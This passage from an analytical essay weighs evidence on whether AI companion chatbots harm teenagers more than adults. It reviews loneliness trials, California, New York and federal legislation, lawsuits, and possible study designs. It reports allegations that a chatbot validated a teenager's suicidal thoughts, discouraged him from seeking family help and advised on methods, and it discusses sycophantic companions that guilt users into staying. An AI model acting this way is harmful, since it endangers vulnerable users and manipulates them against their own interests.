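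De Freitas points out that the students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people. The trial is therefore better evidence of a missed benefit than of harm. A student who talks to a chatbot on an evening when she would otherwise have texted a classmate may miss that benefit, even though the chatbot does her no damage.

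The largest trial did find harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that they had enjoyed the conversations and puts the number of participants in the trial at 12,365.

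Because participants were randomly assigned, existing loneliness cannot explain this result. But a trial with about 6,000 people in each group can detect a difference as small as 0.05 standard deviations, so an effect can be statistically clear and still small. The smaller trials would almost certainly have missed an effect of that size, which may be why they seem to contradict the French trial.

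The control group in France also had no task. Thinking about one's personal life every day might encourage brooding even without a chatbot, and a group that kept a diary would have helped to separate the effect of reflection from that of the chatbot. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out. That fits the result about dinners. One conversation a day can leave the evening free, so a change in people's inclination to see others seems more likely than a lack of time.

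### What happens over a year

Month-long trials cannot show what happens to people who use companions for much longer. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They report that people whose social use of chatbots increased became lonelier afterward, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation.

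The results differed on a broader and more stable measure. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn think that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make it worse, but they urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The evidence that chatbot use worsens loneliness depends on the single question, so it is somewhat weaker than the evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use. Huang and colleagues' half-year study of Chinese pupils found a similar pattern.

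*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) also measured contact with people. It surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with well-being about 0.15 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two figures gives the part of the association between chatbot use and well-being that runs through human contact, which is about 0.025 standard deviations lower well-being for each standard deviation of more intensive use.

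Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that lower contact explains only about 30 per cent of the association between heavy use and lower well-being (0.025 out of 0.085 standard deviations), although they conclude that it is the main explanation. After they accounted for contact, heavy use was still associated with well-being that was 0.06 standard deviations lower. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that does not show that there is no remaining association.

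A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use. Someone whose friends had moved away during the year might have turned to Character.AI as a result. Chatbot use at the start of the year had no significant direct association with well-being at the end.

People may also overestimate how much a chatbot has changed their social lives. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 people aged 18 to 29. Heavier users were much more likely to say that AI had replaced some of their time with others (a correlation of 0.44), but they reported seeing friends and family only slightly less often (−0.11). Part of this difference may arise because the questions about AI use and about AI replacing time with others had similar wording.

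None of these studies compared adults with teenagers. Displacement might matter more at 14 because, as Ha and her colleagues argue, adolescents are still learning to resolve conflicts and set boundaries, and they learn this by dealing with people. But most 14-year-olds still see their classmates on weekdays.

### Short relief and lasting benefit

The evidence of benefit is strongest over short periods. In experiments described by Knowledge at Wharton, people felt significantly less lonely after talking for 15 minutes to a friendly and empathetic chatbot, about as much as after talking to another person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a smaller effect, and a useless one had none. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, which reports these experiments, also describes a week of daily use in which each conversation brought some relief. De Freitas, one of its authors, notes that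 the relief did not build up from one session to the next.

That is compatible with the French result. A conversation can make someone feel better that evening but leave them a little lonelier by the end of the month, for instance if it removes the discomfort that would have led them to phone a friend. A teenager's report that a companion helps her may therefore be accurate without establishing whether it is good for her in the long run.

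Some longer studies do find benefits. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who used a companion designed to promote wellness had better emotional and general well-being than students without it. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, though she mentions no comparison group. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* and found the best evidence for chatbots that deliver structured therapy, which can reduce symptoms in the short term. Evidence that ordinary companions reduce loneliness over the long term was still emerging.

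Benefits may also go to people who need them less. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, but this was clear only among those who had started with strong support from family and friends. Feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people. Hu did not measure whether these students had been avoiding people.

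Some teenagers would realistically get no help without a chatbot. Ha and her colleagues mention those who are disabled, live in rural areas, are LGBTQIA+ or have little access to counselling. A gay 15-year-old who cannot safely talk to his parents might gain more from a chatbot than most adults would because of its privacy and lack of judgement, the same features that worry psychologists.

### Exposure, effect and recovery

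Teenagers could still come to more harm than adults through any of these routes, in three quite different ways. They might have more potentially harmful conversations, each conversation might be more likely to harm them, or they might take longer to recover. A simple formula separates these possibilities:

days of harm = conversations × chance that a conversation does harm × days the harm lasts

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 users over a month.

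| Group | Conversations per user | Chance of harm per conversation | Days each harm lasts | Total days of harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adults | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Teenagers with more exposure | 40 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 400 |
| Teenagers with a greater effect | 20 | 2 in 1,000 | 10 | 400 |
| Teenagers with slower recovery | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 400 |

Teenagers could suffer twice as much harm as adults because they use AI companions more, because the same use affects them more, or because they recover more slowly. A remedy that suits one of these cases may do little in another. If teenagers only use companions more, cutting their use to the adult level removes the difference, and there is no special developmental risk. A greater effect or a slower recovery would be a special developmental risk only if their stage of development caused it, rather than, say, a shortage of therapists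 for children.

Supervision and legal status could both increase a teenager's exposure to harm. A teenager who wants to use an adults-only app has to lie about her age, and the company may show her the same sexual content it shows adults. She has a reason to hide the app from her parents, and if a conversation frightens her, she may not report it for fear of getting into trouble. Supervision can also protect her, because a parent may notice that she is awake at two in the morning, while an adult who lives alone may have nobody to notice.

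Inexperience is the most plausible reason for a greater effect on teenagers. A teenager may not know that a therapist would never promise to keep a suicide plan secret, or that a partner who sulks whenever she leaves is behaving badly. But age is only a rough guide to experience, and other differences may matter more. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports a Stanford study of Character.AI users in which companions seemed to reinforce loneliness, particularly among people with few social contacts. By that measure, an isolated 50-year-old would be at greater risk than a popular 15-year-old. But Guingrich and Graziano found that the 31 most psychologically vulnerable Replika users in their trial reported no greater effect on their social lives than the other 47 did.

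Recovery from harm has had the least attention. An adult who realizes that a companion has made things worse can seek therapy, move or look for new friends at work. A 14-year-old often needs a parent's permission to see a therapist, which may mean revealing what she told the chatbot, and she cannot easily change her school or home. She may also have people around her who will help without being asked. Suppose she and a 35-year-old both ignore their friends for a month while talking to a companion. His friends may be glad to hear from him afterwards, while hers may have formed a new group without her. If researchers measured loneliness only on the last day of that month, the two could have identical scores, and the study would miss the difference in how easily they recover.

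## How policy uses the developmental argument

Campaigners and lawmakers in the United States cite teenagers' vulnerability to AI companions to support bans for minors, rules on how chatbots behave, age checks and lawsuits. Psychologists have presented the argument about reward sensitivity to legislators, but the resulting laws reflect little of it, and most target specific things that chatbots do.

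### Laws, bills and company rules

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, became law on October 13, 2025. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, these can include general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

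Some duties in SB 243 protect users of every age. A company must have a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

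On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations with them. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban". His concern was reasonable because nobody can fully predict a chatbot's replies, so a cautious company might have concluded that no product was safe to offer.

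On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, a compromise bill named after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported it. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The version before the Assembly in June limited minors to one hour per conversation and two hours a day, prohibited "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, and required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them.

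New York went further on October 28. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027 and lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors. They include flattery, claims to have human emotions, encouragement of secrecy, and any suggestion of a personal relationship with the user. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said several of the categories are broad or undefined and asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

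The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would ban AI companions for minors outright. Senators introduced it six weeks after Prinstein's testimony, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote in late June, according to a critique by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank (*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions*, 2026).

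Josh Hawley's substitute text for the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) would make companies freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Ticking a box or typing a birth date would not be enough. Companies could face fines of up to $250,000 for making chatbots available if they know, or recklessly disregard, that the chatbots engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or push them towards suicide.

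Companies have also set their own rules. After several lawsuits, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from its chatbots. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their children's and notifies the parents if ChatGPT detects acute distress. Meta introduced parental controls that include daily time limits.

### Development in the legal texts

Hawley's text includes a finding that companions can "exploit the developmental vulnerabilities of minors". The finding does not mention the brain, reward or self-control. "Developmental vulnerabilities" could equally mean inexperience or dependence on adults, so senators who disagree about the science can all vote for it. Two findings later, the text calls protecting children "a compelling governmental interest", a phrase that matters if companies challenge the law on free-speech grounds.

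New York's law has no findings and does not mention the brain. In *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, Senator Gonzalez's office described the original bill as drawing on the latest research on companions and young users. The text comes closest to a theory of adolescence in its definition of deception, which covers replies that could mislead "credulous and unthinking minors". That phrase describes poor judgement or inexperience rather than a craving for approval.

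The June version of California's SB 1119 instead required companies to assess "differential risks across age groups and developmental stages", using academic research and data from actual use. This requirement suits the evidence better than a finding that the risk exists, because it makes companies look for a difference without assuming one. Companies have an interest in finding their own products safe, but the bill also provided for independent audits and gave qualified researchers a way to study anonymized audit data.

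### What a court has to decide

Most of the lawsuits over deaths concern what a chatbot said to one person. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Floridian, had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot before his suicide, and his mother sued. The judge rejected the company's free-speech defence and let the case proceed as a product liability claim, which treats the chatbot as a defective product. The parties settled, so the court never ruled on whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

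Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and advised him on methods. Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a 23-year-old Texan during a four-hour conversation before his suicide. If both accounts are accurate, the same kind of failure occurred with a 16-year-old and a 23-year-old, and a court could find the product defective in either case without evidence about adolescent reward sensitivity.

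Brain research would not help much to prove causation in such cases, because even a large average difference between teenagers and adults cannot establish that a particular conversation led to a particular death. It might help more to show what a company should have foreseen. If good evidence showed that flattery affects 14-year-olds far more than adults, a company that marketed a flattering chatbot to 14-year-olds would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

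In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to Levy, they accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. The deception accusation does not depend on the user's age.

The social media trials of 2026 suggest how courts may handle expert evidence about AI companions. Earlier in the year, plaintiffs won verdicts against Meta and YouTube. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions as product design defects, and that experts reject the science of addiction behind the verdicts. In a case against Meta and Snap, the plaintiffs blame features such as endless scrolling for keeping them hooked, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*.

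In Tennessee, witnesses disagreed about whether heavy social media use amounts to addiction. A psychologist testified that his field widely accepts that social media can cause addiction-like behaviour, and that social media is a challenge in the lives of 15 to 20 per cent of his patients (Law360's *Social Media Use Has Addiction Hallmarks, Meta Jury Told*). A Meta safety executive conceded that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram, but said she had seen evidence only of "problematic use" (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*).

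Neither witness's testimony is good evidence about teenagers in general, because people who see a psychologist are more troubled than average and the executive works for the defendant. Adults can also become addicted, so even convincing testimony about addiction would not establish a special developmental risk. A verdict does not settle a scientific dispute either, since jurors decide legal responsibility based on the evidence they are shown.

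The evidence would also need adapting before it could be used against chatbots, because a companion has no endless feed. The nearest equivalent is probably the message that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye, but De Freitas's experiments on those messages used a general sample, not teenagers.

### The case for acting early

Mark Warner, one of the GUARD Act's sponsors, argued in his office's *Warner Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025) that Congress "can't afford to wait until more kids are hurt". This is a serious argument, and it does not require the reward theory to be true. The worst possible harm is death by suicide, which is irreversible, while legislators can repeal a restriction if the fear turns out to be exaggerated. By the time good long-term studies are finished, today's 14-year-olds will be adults and the products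 will have changed.

Invented figures show how far this reasoning can go. Suppose that companions prevent 20 suicidal crises a year among teenagers by comforting them, and that there is also some chance, p, that they cause 200. A ban would prevent 200p crises on average and would allow 20 that the companions would have prevented. It would therefore reduce the expected number of crises if

200p > 20, or p > 0.10

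A legislator who thought there was a 15 per cent chance companions were this dangerous would have good reason to vote for a ban, even while believing they were probably safe. But if companions prevented 100 crises a year instead of 20, that chance would have to be above 50 per cent to justify a ban. The case for a precautionary ban therefore depends on the benefits as well as the harms, and researchers have measured neither well in teenagers.

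The argument that a ban can later be repealed is also weaker than it looks. A 15-year-old who loses her only confidant to a ban this year gains nothing from its repeal when she is 19. Legislators also rarely have much reason to revisit a popular child safety law. Still, laws that differ from state to state could at least give researchers something to compare.

The same reasoning gives stronger support to measures that deprive teenagers of little, such as stopping a chatbot from offering sexual role-play to a 13-year-old, than to a ban on every companion, which might deprive some teenagers of a great deal. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) similarly argues for targeted safeguards and parental controls over blanket bans. She counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that many copy approaches that failed with social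 media.

### Who loses from a ban

ITIF argues that companions can benefit minors as therapists, personalized tutors or coaches. This overstates the case for therapy, because the best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots that deliver structured treatment, not from ordinary companions. But a ban could cover more chatbots than its supporters intend. Hawley's definition of a companion includes a chatbot that simulates emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A general-purpose chatbot that responds warmly when a teenager describes a bad day might qualify.

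Under a ban, few teenagers would lose their main source of support, since Common Sense Media found that most children would turn to a person first. But lonely children were more likely to choose a chatbot, and some of them probably have nobody safe to tell. A ban would help them more if it came with money for school counsellors or crisis lines.

When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he raised a different objection, that teenagers must learn to use AI safely and cannot do so if the law keeps them away from it. This argument is more persuasive for homework assistants than for simulated romantic partners. Still, someone who first uses an AI companion at 18, with no parent watching, may be no better prepared than she would have been at 16.

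### Why the line is at 18

Both the GUARD Act and New York's law apply to everyone under 18. That cutoff would be odd if the purpose were to protect people while their reward sensitivity is highest. In the study of eleven countries, sensation seeking peaked just before age 19, so a ban would end near the peak. In Zurich, it peaked at 15. If legislators relied on the claim that the brain matures at 25, they would have to restrict adults under 25 too, including university students and soldiers.

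California's age cutoffs do not suggest a biological threshold either. Its new social media law applies to addictive features for users under 16, while SB 1119 protects minors up to 18 and, in the June version, lets parents disable access for children under 16. A separate California law will require phones and computers to signal whether a user is under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, or an adult. Companies could use these signals to treat a 12-year-old differently from a 17-year-old, but the research on reward offers little guidance on what the differences should be.

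The better reason for choosing 18 is legal. Minors have limited capacity to make binding decisions, and parents and the state are responsible for protecting them. The law generally lets adults take risks that it would not let children take, even when the risks are equally large. An age limit based on this principle is somewhat arbitrary, as every age limit is, but it does not depend on any sudden change in the brain at 18.

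Any such age limit burdens adults, who must show that they are over it. Hawley's text would allow checks based on identity documents or financial accounts. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that does not rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. An earlier version of SB 1119 avoided much of the problem by letting companies either check ages or apply most of the protections to everyone.

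### Matching the remedy to the cause

Legislators can choose the wrong remedy if they misunderstand how chatbots cause harm. Limiting flattery and agreement would address harm from constant praise, but if the problem is what a chatbot says to someone who is suicidal, the remedy is to correct those replies for users of every age.

Suppose a million minors and four million adults use a chatbot, and each year its bad replies to users in crisis seriously harm one in every 10,000 users in both groups. That comes to 100 minors and 400 adults a year. The table assumes that each remedy works exactly as intended and that nobody evades it.

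| Remedy | Minors protected | Adults protected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Less flattery for minors | 0 | 0 |
| Ban for minors | 100 | 0 |
| Better crisis replies for minors | 100 | 0 |
| Better crisis replies for everyone | 100 | 400 |

Limiting flattery does not prevent the harm here because flattery did not cause it. The ban protects minors but leaves the other four-fifths of the victims exposed, and it takes the chatbot away from 999,900 minors it was not harming in this way.

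A crisis protocol applies only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. If a 14-year-old gradually stops seeing her friends because a companion agrees with all her complaints about them, she may never write anything that triggers it. Limiting how readily companions agree with users might help her, and it might help adults too. The California Assembly committee's analysis cites a study in *Science* by Cheng and others in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to repair a conflict.

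How companies limit praise also matters. If a company complied with New York's law by having its chatbot praise minors at random, half as often as before, the chatbot could become more like a slot machine, because its praise would be rarer but still unpredictable. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked California to prohibit unpredictable rewards as well. A chatbot that praised only good work would be better because its praise would be both less frequent and more predictable, although someone would have to decide what counts as good.

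Some protections may work against each other. New York's law tries to discourage attachment by prohibiting a chatbot from using what a minor said about her health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session. Read literally, this rule would stop the chatbot from considering suicidal thoughts she mentioned the day before. The law also restricts unprompted questions about a minor's emotions, which could include asking whether she feels better.

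The typical user in the Aura phone records spent only seconds a day on AI, so a two-hour time limit would probably affect only a small number of very heavy users. Those users may need it most, but the limit would not protect a teenager who received a dangerous reply in her first five minutes.

### Which policies need teenagers to be different

Most of these policies can be justified without a special developmental risk. The table shows what each one needs instead.

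| Policy | Main premise | Special developmental risk needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocols for all users | Bad replies can cause serious harm | No |
| Disclosure that a chatbot is AI | People may be misled | No |
| No sexual role-play with minors | Companies should not offer it to children | No |
| Parental controls and alerts | Parents are responsible for their children | No |
| Lawsuit over a death | A defective product contributed to it | No |
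| Limits on flattery for minors only | Flattery does harm, and adults may choose to accept it | Not necessarily |
| Ban on companions for minors | Harm to minors outweighs the benefits | Not necessarily |
| Warning that teenagers face more danger than adults from the same use | Teenagers are harmed more because of their stage of development | Yes |
| Restrictions on 18- to 24-year-olds because their brains are immature | Immaturity makes them more vulnerable than older adults | Yes |

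Supporters of a ban for minors can justify it in two ways. They can argue that AI companions harm teenagers more than adults, which requires evidence of an age-by-exposure interaction. Or they can argue that companions do more harm than good at any age, and that the state may protect children from such products while leaving adults free to choose. The second argument requires good evidence of net harm to minors, but no comparison with adults.

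The case for parental alerts can be made without showing that adolescents face a special developmental risk, but it assumes that parents will help. A gay 15-year-old who has not come out to his parents might stop confiding in a chatbot if he knew that it could alert them. The June version of SB 1119 required companies to tell children with linked accounts that their parents could be alerted. Brain scans cannot predict how families will respond, so they cannot show whether alerts save more teenagers than they deter from confiding.

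## Study designs that could settle the question

Researchers have run trials of AI companions with adults and surveyed teenagers about them, but no published trial appears to compare the effects on the two groups. That comparison requires a definition of "effect", and Rohrer and Murayama (2023) explain the usual one in *These are not the effects you are looking for*. Let Y be a 14-year-old's loneliness at the end of a month, with Y(1) its value if she uses a companion that month and Y(0) its value if she doesn't. The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because she cannot live through the same month twice. But if researchers randomly assign many 14-year-olds to use a companion or not, the two groups should be alike at the start, and the difference in their average loneliness at the end estimates the average effect.

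The average effect among people of age *a* is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | a]

where E means the average. If higher scores are worse, a special developmental risk at 14 compared with 25 means that

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | 14] − E[Y(1) − Y(0) | 25] > 0

A study of teenagers alone can estimate the effect of AI companions on teenagers, but not how it differs from the effect on adults. Even a well-measured difference would not prove that development is responsible, because 14-year-olds also have less freedom than 25-year-olds and grew up with different technology. Testing more than two ages would help. If reward sensitivity is the cause, harm should peak between 15 and 19, when sensation seeking does, whereas if inexperience is the cause, harm should be greatest in the youngest users and decline steadily with age.

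Researchers also have to specify what participants do instead of using a chatbot, since Y(0) is the outcome under that alternative. In the University of British Columbia trial, a chatbot did no better than a journal but worse than texting a fellow student, so its apparent effect depended on the alternative. A study comparing teenagers with adults needs to give both groups the same alternative, or at least equally attractive ones.

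Researchers should also choose the scale for comparing effects before they see the data, because an effect can be equal at two ages in percentage points but unequal in relative terms. Scientifically Sound's *Understanding interaction (subgroup) analysis in randomised studies* (2019) points out that many trials use logistic regression, which compares ratios. Such an analysis could therefore show an age difference where percentage points show none.

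### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial assigns half of its N participants to a companion and half to something else. If researchers measure harm in standard deviations, the standard error of the estimated effect (the typical size of its chance error) is 2/√N. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, the effect has to be 2.8 times the standard error. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in one age group therefore takes

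N = (2.8 × 2 / 0.2)² = 784

To compare two age groups, researchers estimate the effect in each half of the sample and subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses half as many people, and the difference includes the errors in both, so the standard error doubles to 4/√N.

| What the trial should detect | Calculation | People needed in total |
|---|---|---:|
| An effect of 0.2 in one age group | (2.8 × 2 / 0.2)² | 784 |
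| A difference of 0.2 between the effects in two age groups | (2.8 × 4 / 0.2)² | 3,136 |
| A difference of 0.1 between the effects in two age groups | (2.8 × 4 / 0.1)² | 12,544 |

The difference would be 0.2 standard deviations if, for example, companions harmed teenagers by that amount and adults not at all. A difference of 0.1 is more realistic if companions harm both groups to some extent. The trial in France had 12,365 participants, so a study of the necessary size is possible, though that trial included only adults.

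The formulas come from Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). The figure of 16 applies when the difference between groups is half as large as the average effect. In that case, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10 per cent chance of detecting the difference. When it does detect the difference, it will on average exaggerate it more than threefold. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) found in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* that four times the sample is enough if the difference is as large as the average effect.

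Researchers with too few participants may be tempted to test each age group separately and report that only teenagers showed a significant effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many small studies seem to find differences between groups. Suppose a companion harms teenagers and adults equally, by 0.2 standard deviations, and researchers test 784 of each. Each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm. The chance of detecting it in teenagers but missing it in adults is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent, so about one such trial in six would wrongly suggest that companions harm teenagers more than adults.

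### A randomized trial across ages

The best template for such a trial is a British experiment with adults. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They did this by adding a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations in different amounts, much as a drug trial varies the dose. Users can't easily undo this by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

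In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the warmer versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. These effects were strongest for the moderately warm version. Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional or social health after a month.

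In 23 per cent of participants, Kirk and colleagues found what they describe as wanting a chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. But they sorted people by whether their ratings rose or fell over four weeks, so chance fluctuations would put some people in this group. Being in the group also doesn't mean that a person came to harm.

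Repeating the experiment with participants aged 13 to 30 would test Prinstein's argument directly. If flattery and affection affect adolescents more strongly than adults, the difference between the warm and cold versions should be larger at 15 than at 28, both in the wish to continue and in loneliness or depression some months later. The comparison would isolate the effect of a chatbot's manner, but finding out whether teenagers are better off with a cold chatbot or none at all would require a group with no chatbot.

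Such a trial might need fewer people than the table suggests. Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of warmth on emotional health to within 0.05 standard deviations, about half the margin that the simple formula gives for the roughly 1,800 people who finished, mainly because they adjusted for each person's health at the start. If half of the participants had been teenagers, and teenagers' scores were as stable as adults' over a month, the same trial could have detected a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations between warmth's effects on teenagers and on adults.

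Researchers could instead ask existing users to cut down. This would avoid introducing companions to people who don't already use them, and it would show what happens when heavy users stop, which is close to what parents and lawmakers want to know. But the results would apply only to people who had chosen to use companions, and many participants would not stick to the limit.

Imperfect compliance can also create a false age difference. Suppose that cutting down reduces loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations at any age, but 80 per cent of the adults follow the instruction and only 40 per cent of the teenagers do. The average improvement will be 0.16 in adults and 0.08 in teenagers. Dividing each figure by the share who complied, which researchers would need usage logs to find out, gives 0.2 at both ages. This correction works if the instruction affects loneliness only by changing how much people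 use the companion.

In a randomized trial, researchers should not compare people who ended up using the chatbot for the same number of minutes. Fang and colleagues held daily use constant when they compared ChatGPT's voice and text versions, and found less loneliness with voice. But people assigned to the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing them at equal minutes matches an average voice user with an unusually keen text user, which loses the benefit of random assignment. If warmth harms teenagers by keeping them talking, holding minutes constant would also hide part of that harm.

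Friendships between participants can bias a trial with teenagers, a problem that trials with adult strangers avoid. Zhang and colleagues note that when someone turns from friends to a chatbot, the friends lose company too. If Leila is given an AI companion and her best friend is in the comparison group, both might become lonelier, and the trial would underestimate the harm to teenagers. Researchers could assign whole classes instead of individuals, but classmates resemble one another, so each extra pupil adds less information. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the trial would need 1 + 24 × 0.05, or 2.2, times as many people.

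The main ethical objection to a trial is that it would expose children to something researchers suspect is harmful. Researchers can reduce the risk by recruiting teenagers who already use chatbots, excluding sexual content, monitoring conversations for signs of crisis and agreeing in advance when to stop the trial. But each safeguard makes the results less realistic. Guingrich and Graziano asked permission to read participants' conversations only at the end of their trial, so that people would chat naturally. Researchers who watch for suicidal messages have to tell teenagers and their parents at the start, and a teenager who knows that an adult may be reading will probably confide less. If researchers exclude teenagers who have been suicidal, they will learn little about the group that causes the most concern.

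Ending the trial could also be painful for participants. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. People who post about a companion are probably unusually attached to it, so the study does not show how common such grief is. Still, in the British experiment, sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A trial with 14-year-olds should let them reduce their use gradually and check on them afterwards.

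### Comparing human and chatbot approval in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment would be quicker and safer. Adolescents and adults would each receive short messages about something they had made, such as a drawing or a piece of writing. The messages would be either warm or neutral, and would come from either a chatbot or a person the participant's age. Participants could then press a button rapidly to earn another message from the same source, much as Tomova and colleagues had teenagers work for points after a period alone. The number of presses would measure how much participants wanted another message, which is closer to Prinstein's "craving" than a rating of how likeable a chatbot seems.

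Researchers would subtract each person's response to neutral messages from their response to praise. If the argument about adolescent reward is right, this difference will be larger in adolescents than in adults when the praise comes from a chatbot. If it is larger only when the praise comes from a person, adolescents are especially sensitive to their peers, and the argument does not extend to chatbots.

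Because each person provides both measurements, 784 people would be enough to detect an age difference of 0.2 standard deviations in this score. With 20 adolescents and 20 adults, as many people as in Tomova and colleagues' experiment, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Brain scans would add little at this stage because they rank individuals so poorly. A cheaper first step would be to analyse the ratings that Kim and colleagues have already collected from parents.

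The design's weakness is that it measures how much people want another compliment, which is not the same as harm. Someone may work hard for a chatbot's praise one afternoon and lose interest within a week, as the adults in the British experiment partly did. Age also affects how people respond to the task, since pressing a button for a stranger's compliment may seem sillier at 30 than at 14. The neutral messages help with this only if both groups find them equally dull.

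The ethical risks are modest, though it would be unkind to tell a self-conscious 14-year-old that a classmate had admired her drawing and then reveal that nobody had. Researchers could avoid the lie by having real teenagers and adults look at the work and choose from the same list of messages as the chatbot. They would then need enough participants to account for better drawings earning more praise.

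### Following people over time with usage logs

Long-term studies can follow actual users of AI companions for years without assigning anyone to a group. Studies of young people and technology have often been short and relied on participants' own estimates of their screen time, according to experts cited in *Everyday Digital Technology Use and Youth Health* (Banerjee and Holly, 2026), a review that found 267 longitudinal studies. Usage logs, like the Aura records, would measure exposure more accurately.

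Ideally, researchers would combine logs of both sides of the conversation with short questionnaires every few weeks, in teenagers and adults. They would also need to recruit many more heavy users than a random sample contains.

The difficult part is the analysis. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, explains that an ordinary cross-lagged model, like the one Huang and colleagues used, mixes differences between people with changes within a person. The two can even show opposite associations. For example, people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks than people who don't, but a burst of intense exercise can bring one on.

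The random-intercept cross-lagged model tries to separate them by dividing each score into three parts:

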